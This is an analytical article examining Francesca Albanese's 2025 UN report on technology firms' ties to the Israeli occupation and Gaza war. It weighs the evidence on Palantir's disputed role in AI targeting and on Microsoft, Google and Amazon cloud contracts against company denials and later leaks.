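# Francesca Albanese's 2025 UN report on technology companies, the Israeli occupation and the Gaza war

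## What the report is and how it judges companies

*From economy of occupation to economy of genocide* (2025), by the Italian jurist Francesca Albanese, is a report to the United Nations Human Rights Council on the companies that do business with the Israeli occupation of Palestinian territory. She accuses firms in eight sectors of sustaining the occupation and of profiting from what she calls a genocide in Gaza. The best-known companies in the technology sector are Palantir, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, which she links to Israel's use of artificial intelligence and cloud services (computing power, storage and software rented from a provider's data centres).

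Israel captured the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Gaza Strip in 1967. On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. The war that followed in Gaza has killed more than 70,000 Palestinians, according to reports cited in allAfrica's *Israel Has Until 2029 to Answer South Africa's Genocide Case* (2026).

### The author and her thesis

Albanese became Special Rapporteur on the Palestinian territories occupied since 1967 in May 2022 and still held the post in late November 2026, when Martínez (2026) profiled her in *¿Quién es Francesca Albanese?*. A Special Rapporteur is an independent, unpaid expert whom the Human Rights Council appoints to report on a country or a theme. She can gather information, put allegations to governments and companies, and publish her findings. She does not speak for the UN, cannot compel anyone to hand over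 documents, and has no power to judge or punish. Courts and ministers may use her conclusions but are not bound by them. The Council's predecessor wrote the mandate in 1993 to cover only violations by Israel, which Israel's supporters have long cited as a sign of bias.

Albanese argues that before October 2023 companies earned money from an "economy of occupation". Some supplied the arms, surveillance and demolition machinery used to push Palestinians off their land. Others helped settlers replace them through construction, resource extraction and trade, while banks and universities provided money and legitimacy. After October 2023, she says, the same firms and tools served a military campaign that she regards as genocide. Surveillance systems that had enforced segregation were used for targeting, and heavy machinery that had demolished houses in the West Bank was used against Gaza's cities.

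Albanese concludes that the genocide continues "because it is lucrative for many". She cites Israeli military spending, which rose 65 per cent from 2023 to 2024, to $46.5 billion, and the annual profits of the arms makers Elbit Systems and Israel Aerospace Industries, which also rose sharply. The profits show that some firms gained from the war, but they do not prove that it continues for that reason, because Israel's government might have fought the same war had the firms gained nothing. Her evidence better supports the narrower claim that the campaign drew on goods and services from particular companies.

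### How she gathered the evidence

The advance text of *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide*, Albanese's report to the UN Human Rights Council, is dated 16 June 2025. The final version followed on 2 July, and she presented it to the Council on 3 July. In both versions, Albanese says she issued a public call for information, received more than 200 submissions, and used them to build a database of about 1,000 corporate entities. She then informed more than 45 of the entities named in the report of her allegations. The advance text records 15 replies and the final text 18.

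Press accounts put the number of named companies at 48 or at "over 60". Reporters had to make their own counts because the method section gives no total in either version of the report, only the "over 45" entities that Albanese notified. She uses "corporate entities" for private firms, state-owned firms and non-profit bodies, so a count that includes the Technical University of Munich and the University of Edinburgh is higher than a count of businesses alone. The total also depends on how subsidiaries are treated. NewMed Energy belongs to the Delek Group, for example, and the two could be counted as one company or two.

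The report's footnotes vary a good deal in strength. Albanese cites Chevron's own filing with the US securities regulator, which anyone can check, for the $453 million in royalties and taxes the company paid Israel in 2023. She cites a numbered submission, a job advertisement and two online videos for the claim that the Japanese firm FANUC supplies robots to weapons production lines. Her sources for the ownership of the mines and ports behind certain coal shipments to Israel are company web pages and a "confidential submission", which readers cannot inspect. She also draws openly on campaign groups, including the movement for boycotts of Israel. Their research may be accurate, but they chose their targets in advance.

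This method can show that a contract or an investment exists, particularly where the company has published it. It is much weaker at showing what a customer did with a product or what the supplier's managers knew, because that evidence is usually in files Albanese cannot demand. The 1,000 entries do not measure how common complicity is, since people submitted the names of companies they suspected. A company's failure to reply is also not an admission.

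Her database is separate from the one the UN human rights office (OHCHR) keeps, which covers only businesses involved in Israeli settlements. OHCHR's 2023 update listed 97 companies.

### Three questions and three grades

To grade the companies, Albanese uses the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, non-binding standards that the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under them a company may cause a harm, contribute to it, or be directly linked to it through its products or business relationships. In a conflict or an occupation, UN guidance also expects heightened due diligence, meaning a stricter check by the company of its own effects. For that check Albanese's legal annex borrows three questions from a UN Development Programme guide:

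1. Is there an actual or potential harm to human rights, or a conflict, with a connection to the company's activities, products or services?
2. If so, do the company's activities increase the risk of that harm?
3. If so, would those activities be enough in themselves to bring it about?

| Answers | Grade | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to all three | Cause | Stop the activity; provide remedy and reparations |
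| Yes to 1 and 2, no to 3 | Contribute | End its own contribution, if need be by ending the relationship; use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm; cooperate in the remedy |
| Yes to 1 only | Directly linked | Use its leverage to prevent or reduce the harm; if that fails, consider ending the relationship |

A hypothetical firm sells database software to an authority governing an occupied territory. Officials use the software to keep a register of residents and to refuse travel permits to one ethnic group. Because the firm's product is used to do the harm, the firm is at least directly linked to it. Whether the firm also contributes depends on what it did. If it sold a standard licence and officials could have refused the same permits using a rival's product, the firm can argue that it added no risk. It is then only directly linked, and should press the authority to stop, perhaps by making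 renewal of the licence conditional on it. If its engineers adapted the software so that checkpoint computers flag refused names within seconds, the refusals catch more people, and the firm contributes to the harm. The firm does not cause the harm in either case, because officials decide who gets a permit, but it would if it ran the permit office itself.

Albanese writes that a company operating in a conflict will always cause, contribute to or be directly linked with harm, so no company operating in an occupied territory can pass her test. A company can also move into a more serious category without doing anything new. If the database firm fails to change the authority's conduct and keeps working with it, she would count the firm as contributing to the harm.

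The annex is also inconsistent about what counts as causing a violation. Albanese defines it as activity "essential" to the violation being able to occur, but her third question asks whether the activity would be sufficient. If a register could not run without a firm's software, the firm causes the violation under the definition but only contributes to it under the question. This inconsistency is most likely to affect suppliers of cloud services and AI, because their products may be indispensable to an operation in which the customer makes every decision.

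### When help becomes a crime

A company can fail the Guiding Principles without committing a crime. For criminal liability, Albanese relies mainly on aiding and abetting, which means helping someone else commit a crime. It has one requirement about the help and another about the helper's state of mind.

The help must have a material effect on the crime. Albanese notes in a footnote that the most common standard is a "substantial effect", which the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required, while judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) have accepted any effect. She considers it enough that the helper knew or should have known of the crime, even if the helper did not want it to happen. The ICC's founding statute is stricter, since it requires that the helper act "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime". A vendor that sells for profit, knows about the abuse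 and would rather it stopped could meet the knowledge test without meeting the ICC's. National courts that apply the knowledge test therefore pose a greater risk to executives than the ICC does.

"Should have known" is the easiest part of her test to meet. Many courts require actual knowledge, though they may infer it from the circumstances. For complicity in genocide, the helper must also know that the perpetrator intends to destroy the targeted group. In one of the precedents she lists, a court in The Hague in 2005 convicted Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader who had sold Iraq chemicals for poison gas, of complicity in war crimes. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecution had not proved that he knew of the Iraqi leadership's genocidal intent.

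### From a court's advice to a duty to withdraw

The annex's boldest step is Albanese's conclusion that companies have a "prima facie responsibility" to withdraw "totally and unconditionally" from any dealings with any component of the occupation. She derives this from an advisory opinion issued on 19 July 2024 by the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states. The court found Israel's presence in the occupied territory unlawful because it violates the Palestinian right to self-determination and the ban on acquiring territory by force. The judges said that other states must not help maintain that presence and must take steps to prevent trade and investment that help maintain it. They did not address companies, and advisory opinions are not binding.

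Her argument for this is that the opinion put companies on notice, so none can now plead ignorance. No single supplier has the leverage to make Israel end the occupation, and under the Guiding Principles a company whose leverage has failed must consider ending the relationship. She also cites a 2024 legal opinion by the international lawyer Ralph Wilde to argue that if the occupation itself is unlawful, a company cannot justify its own involvement by checking that particular Israeli conduct is acceptable.

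But "consider ending" is a weaker instruction than "withdraw unconditionally". Under the official commentary on the Guiding Principles, a company should weigh the harm its departure might do, whereas Albanese dismisses as specious the argument that divestment would hurt Palestinians. The Principles also state that they create no new obligations in international law. Her conclusions extend to business outside the occupied territory. She writes that "Corporate relations with Israel must cease" until the occupation and apartheid end and Israel makes reparations, whereas the ICJ had told states to distinguish between dealings with Israel and dealings that concern the occupied territory. She also writes that the Court "ordered" the dismantling of the occupation, which an advisory opinion cannot do.

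It follows fairly naturally from the Guiding Principles that companies have a duty to end business that serves settlements or military rule. Concluding that they must leave Israel altogether also requires the premise that Israel's economy and the occupation are inseparable. Albanese repeatedly asserts this premise, which is more persuasive for a service used across the whole government than for a sandwich chain in Tel Aviv.

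Due diligence is a second point of dispute. Albanese writes that it "will not absolve" a company, because responsibility depends on the effect of the company's actions and not on how careful it was. The commentary on the Guiding Principles is milder, warning companies not to assume that due diligence will "automatically and fully" absolve them but adding that it should help them answer legal claims by showing that they took every reasonable step. The lawyers Jonathan Bonnitcha and Robert McCorquodale argued in 2017 that a company should answer for harms it causes itself however careful it was, but for harms by third parties only if it was careless. John Ruggie, who drafted the Principles, and John Sherman disputed this reading in a reply that Albanese cites. Under Bonnitcha and McCorquodale's reading, a software vendor whose customer does the damage could defend itself by showing that it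 had been careful, but under Albanese's it would have almost no defence.

Albanese also applies the phrase "joint criminal enterprise" to the whole economy around the occupation, citing a judgment of the Rwanda tribunal. In criminal law the phrase requires several people with a common criminal purpose, and in its basic form each must share the intent. Judges can infer such a purpose from conduct, without a written plan. But a pension fund, a bulldozer maker and a cloud provider that each pursue their own profit have no evident purpose in common, and the annex does not try to prove one. The phrase makes sense as a description of economic interdependence, but as a criminal charge it lacks its main element, the common purpose. The ICC statute has a provision that would fit suppliers better, though Albanese does not argue for applying it. It covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime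 by a group with a common purpose, knowing what the group intends. The purpose could then belong to a military command, and the supplier would only need to know of it.

### The dispute over the word genocide

Genocide means certain acts, such as killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, committed with intent to destroy that group in whole or in part. Israel denies committing genocide and says its war is lawful and directed at Hamas, not Palestinian civilians. In September 2025 a UN Commission of Inquiry, which is separate from Albanese's office, concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, and Israel rejected the finding. Amnesty International agrees with the Commission in *South Africa ICJ Submission Must Spur States to Press Israel* (2026), a statement published by allAfrica. The ICC's arrest warrants of November 2024 for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu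 and former defence minister Yoav Gallant are for war crimes and crimes against humanity, not genocide.

No court has ruled on whether Israel has committed genocide. South Africa brought its genocide case against Israel to the ICJ in December 2023, and in 2024 the judges ordered Israel to prevent genocidal acts and let aid into Gaza. Those orders are binding, but they protect rights while the case runs and do not decide whether genocide took place. Israel filed its written defence in March 2026. South Africa has until November 2027 to reply and Israel until May 2029 to respond, allAfrica reported. Around the start of September 2026, South Africa sent the Court new material on Israel's failure to comply with the orders. Experts told Frykberg (2026), in *Gaza genocide*, that this was part of the build-up to possible "strong measures" through the UN. A related case, *Nicaragua v. Germany*, is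 further from a result. Albanese cites it for the duty of states to avoid arms transfers that might serve violations, and Germany has asked the judges to dismiss it for lack of jurisdiction, as AFP reported in *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026).

In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), decided on 19 November, the International Court of Justice for the first time held a state responsible for committing genocide, against the Rohingya minority. Nine of the 15 judges accepted that genocidal intent can exist alongside a military objective, according to AsiaOne's *Myanmar genocide judgment may bolster Gaza case against Israel* (2026). They kept the rule that intent must be the only reasonable inference from the facts, but drew that inference from a wider context, including the history of persecution. The Israeli legal scholar Yuval Shany told the reporters that this gives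 South Africa "more avenues to argue for genocide" in its case against Israel.

Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, object that the new approach makes genocide hard to tell apart from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. A think tank with pro-Israeli funding similarly complained that the approach lowers the threshold and will burden Western armies. Mann (2026), in *After Myanmar*, considers the legal case against Israel considerably stronger now, but suspects that the political stakes may make the Court more cautious when it rules on Israel.

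The Guiding Principles apply to any serious human rights harm, so a company's duties depend little on whether that harm is called genocide. The database firm would have much the same duties if the permits served apartheid or a war crime. The distinction matters when a prosecutor charges complicity in genocide, because the defendant must then have known of a genocidal intent, which Israel denies and no court has yet found.

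### What she asks for

Albanese recommends that states impose sanctions and a full arms embargo on Israel, covering existing agreements and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. She classes cloud computing, AI and data analytics as dual-use infrastructure, and in a footnote proposes that states consider such technology under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among several dozen countries. She also asks states to freeze the assets of entities and individuals whose activities may endanger Palestinians.

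Albanese writes that companies should promptly end all activities and relationships that cause, contribute to or are directly linked with violations, and should pay reparations, including through an "apartheid wealth tax" modeled on post-apartheid South Africa. The annex allows a directly linked firm to try using its leverage first, but in the recommendations she gives it the same instruction as a firm that caused the harm. She also asks the ICC and national courts to prosecute executives and companies for their part in international crimes and for laundering the proceeds. The ICC can try only individuals, so any case against a company itself would have to begin in a national court.

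## Palantir: the January 2024 partnership and the dispute over what it supplied

Albanese discusses Palantir in a single paragraph, the only place in the technology section where she suggests that a company's executives had the knowledge and purpose that a criminal charge might require. Her evidence is hard to judge because neither Palantir nor Israel has published a list of what the company supplied.

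### What Palantir sells

Alex Karp, now the chief executive, and the investor Peter Thiel founded Palantir in 2003 with early money from the CIA's venture capital arm, according to *Palantir Technologies Inc*, a critical profile by the American Quaker organisation AFSC. The company sells software that combines and analyses data its customers already hold. An army might keep drone video in one system, intercepted calls in another and fuel records in a third. Palantir's software lets staff search all three together and look for connections. The company's executives recall in Stratechery's *An Interview with Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar* that combining customers' data proved a more valuable business than the analysis they had set out to sell.

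Palantir's main product for armies, intelligence agencies and police is Gotham. Foundry, which it developed mainly for civilian customers, can also handle military logistics, and Gaia puts data on a live map. In 2023 Palantir added the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). Engadget's *Palantir shows off an AI that can go to war* describes AIP as a way to connect large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, to a customer's private network. Users can question their own data and give instructions in ordinary language. AIP is the layer between a model and the customer's data, though some campaigners call it Palantir's own language model.

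Palantir demonstrated AIP with a battlefield scenario, and the platform can analyse enemy targets and propose battle plans. It can also do routine tasks, such as summarising supply reports, so proof that Israel's military uses AIP would not establish that it uses AIP to choose whom to bomb.

### The January 2024 agreement

Karp was in Tel Aviv on 10 January 2024, three months into the war, for Palantir's first board meeting there, which the company called a gesture of solidarity. In an interview quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Supplying Israel With New Tools Since Hamas War Started* (2024), he said, "We have begun supplying different products than we supplied before", but would not say which products.

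The next day Karp and Thiel met Israeli defence officials. On 12 January Josh Harris, an executive vice president, announced a "strategic partnership" with the Ministry of Defense to use Palantir's technology for "war-related missions". Newman (2024), in *Thiel's Palantir, Israel Agree Strategic Partnership for Battle Tech*, reported that the parties disclosed no further details, such as which technology Palantir would provide. She described AIP as background because Palantir had launched it the year before.

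Other writers reported that background as a sale. Later that month, Globes wrote in *What is Palantir doing in Israel?* that Bloomberg had reported Israel was set to buy AIP. In April, Bamford (2024) wrote in *How US Intelligence and an American Company Feed Israel's Killing Machine* that the project "involved selling the ministry" the platform. He may have had his own source, but he names none. BDS Movement's *Palantir Company Complicity Profile* (2026), a campaign document, lists the deployment of AIP as part of the partnership.

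However, Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, understood that Palantir worked on logistics and manpower management for the military and was "not at the heart of Israeli operations". Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, and the Shin Bet security service had examined Palantir's system and rejected it. Globes suggests this was because Palantir supplies its own analysts with the software, so an agency has to discuss secrets with a foreign company's staff and comes to depend on them. Palantir expected tens of millions of dollars from the agreement, a modest sum for a wartime defence contract.

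The American journalist Jack Poulson complained that US reporters had largely ignored this account. In *Israeli competitor to Palantir is proposing "BORDERINT" traveler risk assessments*, Poulson (2024) pointed out that a ministry contract is compatible with a rejection by military intelligence. But Globes named no source for the rejection, and its article covers only the first months of the war. Neither party has published the contract, its price, the products it covers or the units that use them.

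### Albanese's claims and her footnotes

Albanese's best-supported claim is that Palantir expanded its support for the Israeli military after October 2023, for which she cites the company's letter to her. Palantir wrote that its work with the Ministry of Defense began only after the attacks of 7 October and that its earlier Israeli customers were civilian agencies. The letter does not describe the new work.

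She then says there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that Palantir provided predictive policing technology, infrastructure for building and deploying military software, and AIP. UN investigators commonly use that phrase for findings well short of criminal proof. A single footnote lists six sources for all three claims without matching sources to claims.

**Predictive policing.** The relevant source is a 2017 investigation by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, which the French academics' association AURDIP republished as *The Facebook arrests*. After a wave of stabbings and car-rammings began in 2015, Israeli intelligence officers built profiles of likely attackers from age, home village, family problems and social media posts. In little over a year the system picked out about 2,200 Palestinians, of whom Israeli forces arrested about 400. The journalists write that "the Israeli authorities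 developed" the system. They mention a Palantir role in Israel only when citing Guy Caspi, head of the rival firm Fifth Dimension, who told them that his company and Palantir were the only two supplying Israeli security organisations with predictive systems for intelligence.

Caspi was in a position to know the market, and Palantir did not comment. His remark is some evidence that Israel used a predictive product from Palantir, but it does not connect Palantir to this system or these arrests. The military censor cut passages on how the system worked, so there could still be a connection that the article does not report. BDS Movement goes much further than its source when it writes that Palestinians went to prison "as a result of Palantir's racial-profiling systems".

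**Infrastructure for military software.** Albanese cites Palantir's announcement of Palantir Government Web Services, a set of tools governments can use to build and run their own software. The announcement shows only that the product exists. According to BDS Movement, Palantir confirmed on a call with analysts in November 2023 that Israel used the service. Albanese's claim is therefore probably right, though her footnote does not cite the call.

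**AIP.** Albanese cites Palantir's product page and two articles about the company's work for Israel. Bamford's article gives no source for its statement about a sale. The other, from Responsible Statecraft, notes that the parties never disclosed the technology and concludes that it is "not clear" Palantir had any part in Israel's AI targeting. There is stronger evidence from AFSC, which reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, named AIP in February 2024 among the products that Israel's military and intelligence agencies were using, along with Gotham, Foundry and Gaia. If AFSC has reported him accurately, Israel had AIP within weeks of the partnership. What Israel used it for is still unknown, and when Albanese describes it as a tool for "automated decision-making", she goes beyond what these articles establish about its use in Gaza.

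### Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy?

Just before she discusses Palantir, Albanese names three targeting systems that she says the Israeli military developed. A reader could easily infer from this placement that Palantir built them, though she does not say so.

Most of what is publicly known about Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy? comes from the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, which relied on unnamed intelligence officers. Gospel recommends buildings to attack. Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they were militants, and in the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. Where's Daddy? alerted officers when a suspect entered his home, and the air force then often bombed him there along with his family. Officers told the magazines that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name, although they knew that Lavender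 was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

Israel's military replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts acknowledge that the software exists, but they differ over how much its output was checked before a strike.

### Palantir's answers

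Palantir (2025) gave its first detailed denial on 21 April, in a statement to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre responding to articles in The Nation and The Cradle that had linked the company to AI targeting in Gaza. Courtney Bowman, the director of privacy and civil liberties, wrote that Gospel and Lavender predated the partnership and that the company had "no relationship to these programs and their use". Bowman added that Palantir was "proud to support" Israeli defence and national security missions "in other programs and contexts", without naming any. In the statement, the company also objected to journalists treating genocide as settled.

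Albanese wrote to the company the next day, alleging that it was implicated in aiding and abetting actions at serious risk of constituting genocide. Palantir's *Response to the UN SRHRP Letter* (2025), dated 22 May, calls her letter "bewilderingly shapeshifting" and her allegations "wholly false", though its specific answers are narrower than this general denial. The company says it complies with domestic, international and humanitarian law and stands in solidarity with Israel.

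| Allegation | Palantir's answer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| It developed or runs Lavender or Gospel | Denies any involvement | Little, unless new evidence contradicts the denial |
| It has a role in Where's Daddy? | Does not mention the system | Everything; no public evidence points either way |
| It supplied predictive policing in Israel | Denies doing so there or anywhere else | What its software did for Israeli civilian agencies before 2023 |
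| It supplied technology to surveil Palestinians | Says it does not conduct surveillance or sell software to enable "unlawful" surveillance | Analysis of data that Israeli agencies may lawfully hold under Israeli or military law |
| Israel uses AIP in Gaza | Quotes the allegation, then denies involvement in Lavender and Gospel | Whether Israel uses AIP, and for what |
| It supplied infrastructure for military software | Does not address it | Which units use it, and for what |

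AFSC argues that Palantir's silence on Where's Daddy? leaves open the possibility that it powers the system. This is true, but it would also be true of any other system Palantir did not mention. Palantir's answer about AIP is more revealing because the company quoted the allegation at length but denied a different claim.

Other reporting also seems to conflict with two of Palantir's firmer statements. The Haaretz investigation mentions a Danish newspaper's report that Denmark's police had bought a predictive policing platform from Palantir. That is hard to reconcile with "anywhere else" unless the company defines predictive policing more narrowly. AFSC cites a source who says that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, used Gotham for nearly a decade before the war. Palantir could call the Mossad a civilian agency because it is outside the Ministry of Defense, but few readers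 would take the phrase to include an intelligence service.

Albanese cites the letter as evidence of Palantir's expanded support but doesn't mention that Palantir also used it to flatly deny supplying predictive policing. She was free to disbelieve the company, but she should have told her readers about the denial.

Palantir also says that it assesses the risks of new customers, reviews new uses of its products, responds to concerns about misuse, and designs its software so that people make the decisions that affect lives. It does not say what any review of its Israeli work found. Asked about Lavender at the Cambridge Union in May 2024, Thiel, who chairs Palantir's board, said he was "not on top of all the details" because "my bias is to defer to Israel". Deferring to a customer is close to the opposite of heightened due diligence.

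### "Mostly terrorists, that's true"

Karp made the remark in April 2025 on stage at a technology and policy conference in Washington, after a protester accused Palantir of killing Palestinians. Albanese cites only a video of the event. She argues that his reply and the Tel Aviv board meeting are "indicative of executive-level knowledge and purpose" regarding Israel's unlawful use of force.

Karp was retorting to a heckler, but his reply has some value as evidence. He did not deny that his company's products had helped to kill people in Gaza, and by saying "mostly" he conceded that some of the dead were not terrorists. However, he gave no sign of believing that the killings were unlawful. The laws of war allow an army to kill enemy fighters even if some civilians also die, provided those deaths are not excessive. Someone who thinks the dead were mostly terrorists is describing a lawful campaign,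 whether or not the description is accurate. The remark alone therefore falls short of the knowledge test for aiding and abetting, and further short of the ICC's purpose test.

The board meeting is even weaker evidence. It took place two weeks before the ICJ's first order in South Africa's case, and solidarity with a country after a massacre of its civilians does not show a purpose to commit crimes.

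Palantir's later conduct would have given Albanese a better argument. The ICJ's orders and the ICC's warrants were already public when the company wrote to her in May 2025, yet it still declared that it "proudly" supported its Israeli partners. Continued supply after such warnings is evidence of knowledge, or at least of a risk that executives chose to accept. It would not prove purpose, and a prosecutor would still have to connect a particular product to a particular crime.

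### Evidence since the report

The most specific new information comes from Michael Steinberger's biography of Karp, published in late 2025. According to AFSC, it says that the Israeli military used Palantir's software in several raids in Gaza that freed hostages, and that Israel relied on the company in its September 2024 attacks in Lebanon with exploding pagers and radios. Those attacks killed dozens of people and wounded thousands. Most were members of Hezbollah, but at least a dozen unarmed civilians died. UN experts called the attacks a "terrifying violation" of international law.

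If the biography is right, Palantir's role went well beyond the logistics and manpower work that Globes described in January 2024. That makes Albanese's general picture of battlefield support more credible. It does not confirm her three specific claims, because neither account, as AFSC gives it, identifies the product, and the pager attacks took place outside the territory her mandate covers. Freeing hostages is a lawful aim, so the legality of each raid would depend on how soldiers carried it out.

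AFSC also reports that Palantir powers the Civil-Military Coordination Center, which the US military set up in Israel in October 2025 to carry out the Trump administration's plan for Gaza. Palantir's customer for this work is the United States, but the work gives the company a continuing role in how outside powers manage Gaza.

### Investors

The investor decision most clearly about Israel came before the report, in October 2024, when the Norwegian asset manager Storebrand sold its $24 million of Palantir shares. Storebrand cited Palantir's sales to Israel "for use in occupied Palestinian territories", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investor pressure on Palantir builds in response to human rights and governance concerns*. San Francisco State University had sold its shares that August under a new policy on weapons makers. After student protests, the University of San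 Francisco announced in May 2025 that it would sell its shares too.

Larger sales followed in 2026. The Dutch pension fund ABP sold all of its Palantir stock, which had been worth €825 million, and said it weighs risk, cost and sustainability. Cardano, another Dutch investor, sold about $840 million of Palantir stock, 89 per cent of its holding, after reclassifying companies under its sustainability rules. The Belgian bank Argenta cited "sustainability reasons" for selling. KBC, also Belgian, removed Palantir from its socially responsible funds because it judged that the company earned more than 5 per cent of its revenue from military contracts.

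None of these 2026 investors cited Albanese or Israel in the reasons that AFSC and the Resource Centre record. By then Palantir also faced criticism for its work on US deportations and the Pentagon's Maven targeting system. Albanese's report may have added to the pressure, but nothing on record links it to a sale.

In June 2026, Palantir's remaining shareholders voted on whether to demand more disclosure. One proposal asked for an independent report on how the company checks the human rights risks of its defence products, and another asked for a published human rights impact assessment. Both failed, as did a third on political spending. Norway's sovereign wealth fund voted for two of the three, but Palantir's founders hold special shares that give them close to half of all votes.

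## Microsoft, Google and Amazon: the cloud contracts

Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out general-purpose computing, unlike Palantir, which sells tools made for armies and police. The same data centre can store a hospital's appointment lists and an army's intercepted phone calls. Albanese covers the three companies in a few dense paragraphs. She had good evidence that Israel's military relied on them, but little about how it used their services. Some details of that use have since come out, mostly through leaks.

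### Where her claims come from

Albanese writes that Israel's prison service, police, universities and schools use Microsoft's products, including in settlements, and that Microsoft has been integrating its systems across the military since 2003. Her footnotes cite campaign material, an Israeli government procurement page and an Israeli news article. Microsoft (2025) confirmed in a statement of 15 May 2025 that it sells the Ministry of Defense software, professional services, its Azure cloud and AI services such as translation. Albanese appears to be wrong in calling the Israeli development centre Microsoft's largest outside the United States, because Microsoft has long described its centre in Hyderabad, India, that way.

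In 2021 Israel chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud services to the whole government, which Albanese values at $1.2 billion. Military use was planned from the start, and an announcement quoted by Biometric Update described Nimbus as a cloud for "the government, the defense establishment and others". Albanese says that Ministry of Defense spending "largely funded" it. She cites a New York Times article and The Intercept's translation of an appendix to the tender, but gives no amount or share for the ministry's spending. The Intercept has reported from the tender papers that two state-owned arms makers must buy their cloud services through Nimbus. This shows that defence bodies are customers, but the tender was written before the work began, so it cannot show which customer later spent the most.

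She also writes that all three companies give Israel "virtually government-wide access" to their cloud and AI technologies. That is a fair description of Nimbus but fits Microsoft less well, because Microsoft lost the Nimbus tender and sells to the military under separate agreements. Her best source on Google is a January 2025 Washington Post investigation, which used internal documents to show that Google staff pushed from the first weeks of the war to give Israel's military more access to the company's AI tools. One employee warned that the military might otherwise turn to Amazon.

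The claim that the military's own cloud overloaded in October 2023 is among Albanese's strongest, because it comes from Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the military's central computing unit. Dembinsky spoke at an industry conference near Tel Aviv in July 2024, and Abraham (2024), in *Amazon, Google & Microsoft fuel Israeli military aggression*, reported on a recording of the talk. Dembinsky said the ground invasion had added more users than the internal system could handle, and the military went to civilian companies for extra capacity and for their AI services. She had no obvious reason to exaggerate to an audience of soldiers and suppliers.

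As evidence that Microsoft helped the Israeli military, Albanese cites a Guardian investigation from January 2025. Leaked documents showed the company made deals worth at least $10 million to provide thousands of hours of technical support, and the military's use of Azure storage rose by about 60 per cent in the first six months of the war. For Google and Amazon, she cites only a numbered submission. She could have relied instead on Abraham's intelligence sources. In extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they describe "ordering" data from Amazon's cloud and sending it on to a closed military network. One said the companies' speech-to-text tools appealed to superiors because the army would not have to build its own.

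Albanese writes that an Israeli colonel called cloud technology "a weapon in every sense of the word" and cited these companies. The colonel is Dembinsky, and her footnote leads to a Hebrew video of the same talk. In Abraham's account, Dembinsky used the phrase "weapons platform" for the military's internal cloud, which ran applications for marking targets and watching drone footage on the army's own servers. If Albanese means that remark, she has applied it to the companies' cloud services when he was describing the army's. Dembinsky did praise the companies, but for their storage and AI.

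Albanese also lists Amazon.com, the company's online shop, among businesses that "operate directly" in settlements and discriminate in the service they provide. Her source is a 2020 news report that Amazon offered free delivery to settlers in the West Bank, but to Palestinians living nearby only if they gave their country as Israel. Amazon said the difference was due to logistics. The news report supports the charge of unequal treatment at that time, but delivering parcels to a settlement is a looser connection than operating in one.

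### What a provider can see

Suppose a military unit rents storage and a transcription service. The provider's billing records show how many terabytes the unit stores, in which country, and how often it uses the transcription tool. Emails and support requests show what the unit's engineers asked for help with. But the provider has usually promised not to open a customer's files, which here include the recordings, and the unit may have encrypted them with keys that only it holds. If the unit instead runs the provider's software on its own servers, the provider may know little more than that it sold a licence.

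This weakens Albanese's accusation, because proof that a stored phone call led to a particular air strike or arrest would be in Israeli military files. It also weakens the companies' defence, because a company's statement that it found no evidence of misuse means little if it could not look where that evidence was most likely to be, or had agreed not to.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, has long argued that the maker of a general-purpose technology is not liable just because someone misuses it. It applied this argument to Google Photos, a consumer app that Israel's military reportedly used in Gaza to recognise faces, and to some of the ordinary cloud services in Nimbus. But it also saw "cause for concern" and wanted Google and Amazon to explain their roles. EFF later reported that neither company had replied substantively to its letters, and that Amazon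 had not acknowledged them.

### Microsoft's two reviews

In May 2025, after months of staff protests, Microsoft said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and none that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms of service. The company had interviewed dozens of employees, read internal documents and hired an outside firm, which it did not name. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on the government cloud run by other providers.

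Microsoft also disclosed that it had given Israel emergency help after 7 October to find hostages, "including approval of some requests and denial of others". It did not say what it refused. But it would have learned something about what Israel wanted to do from the requests it turned down, so it sometimes knew more than the rest of its statement suggests.

Albanese cites this statement in a footnote for her claim that the cloud contracts offer "minimal restrictions or oversight". It supports the part about oversight, since Microsoft admitted that it had limited means of checking whether the ministry obeyed its restrictions. But Microsoft also listed several restrictions, including a ban on using its services to inflict harm. Albanese's account of the company omits the finding of no evidence.

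On 6 August 2025, five weeks after her final text, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure since 2022. The journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people at the company and in Israeli intelligence. By July 2025, about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio, was stored on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. Sources said that the unit had turned to Microsoft because the military's own servers could not hold a whole population's calls, and that Microsoft engineers had worked with it to secure a separate area of the cloud. Intelligence officers said they had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets.

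Microsoft said it had not known that the unit was collecting civilians' calls. Israel's military denied that it was working with Microsoft to store or process data.

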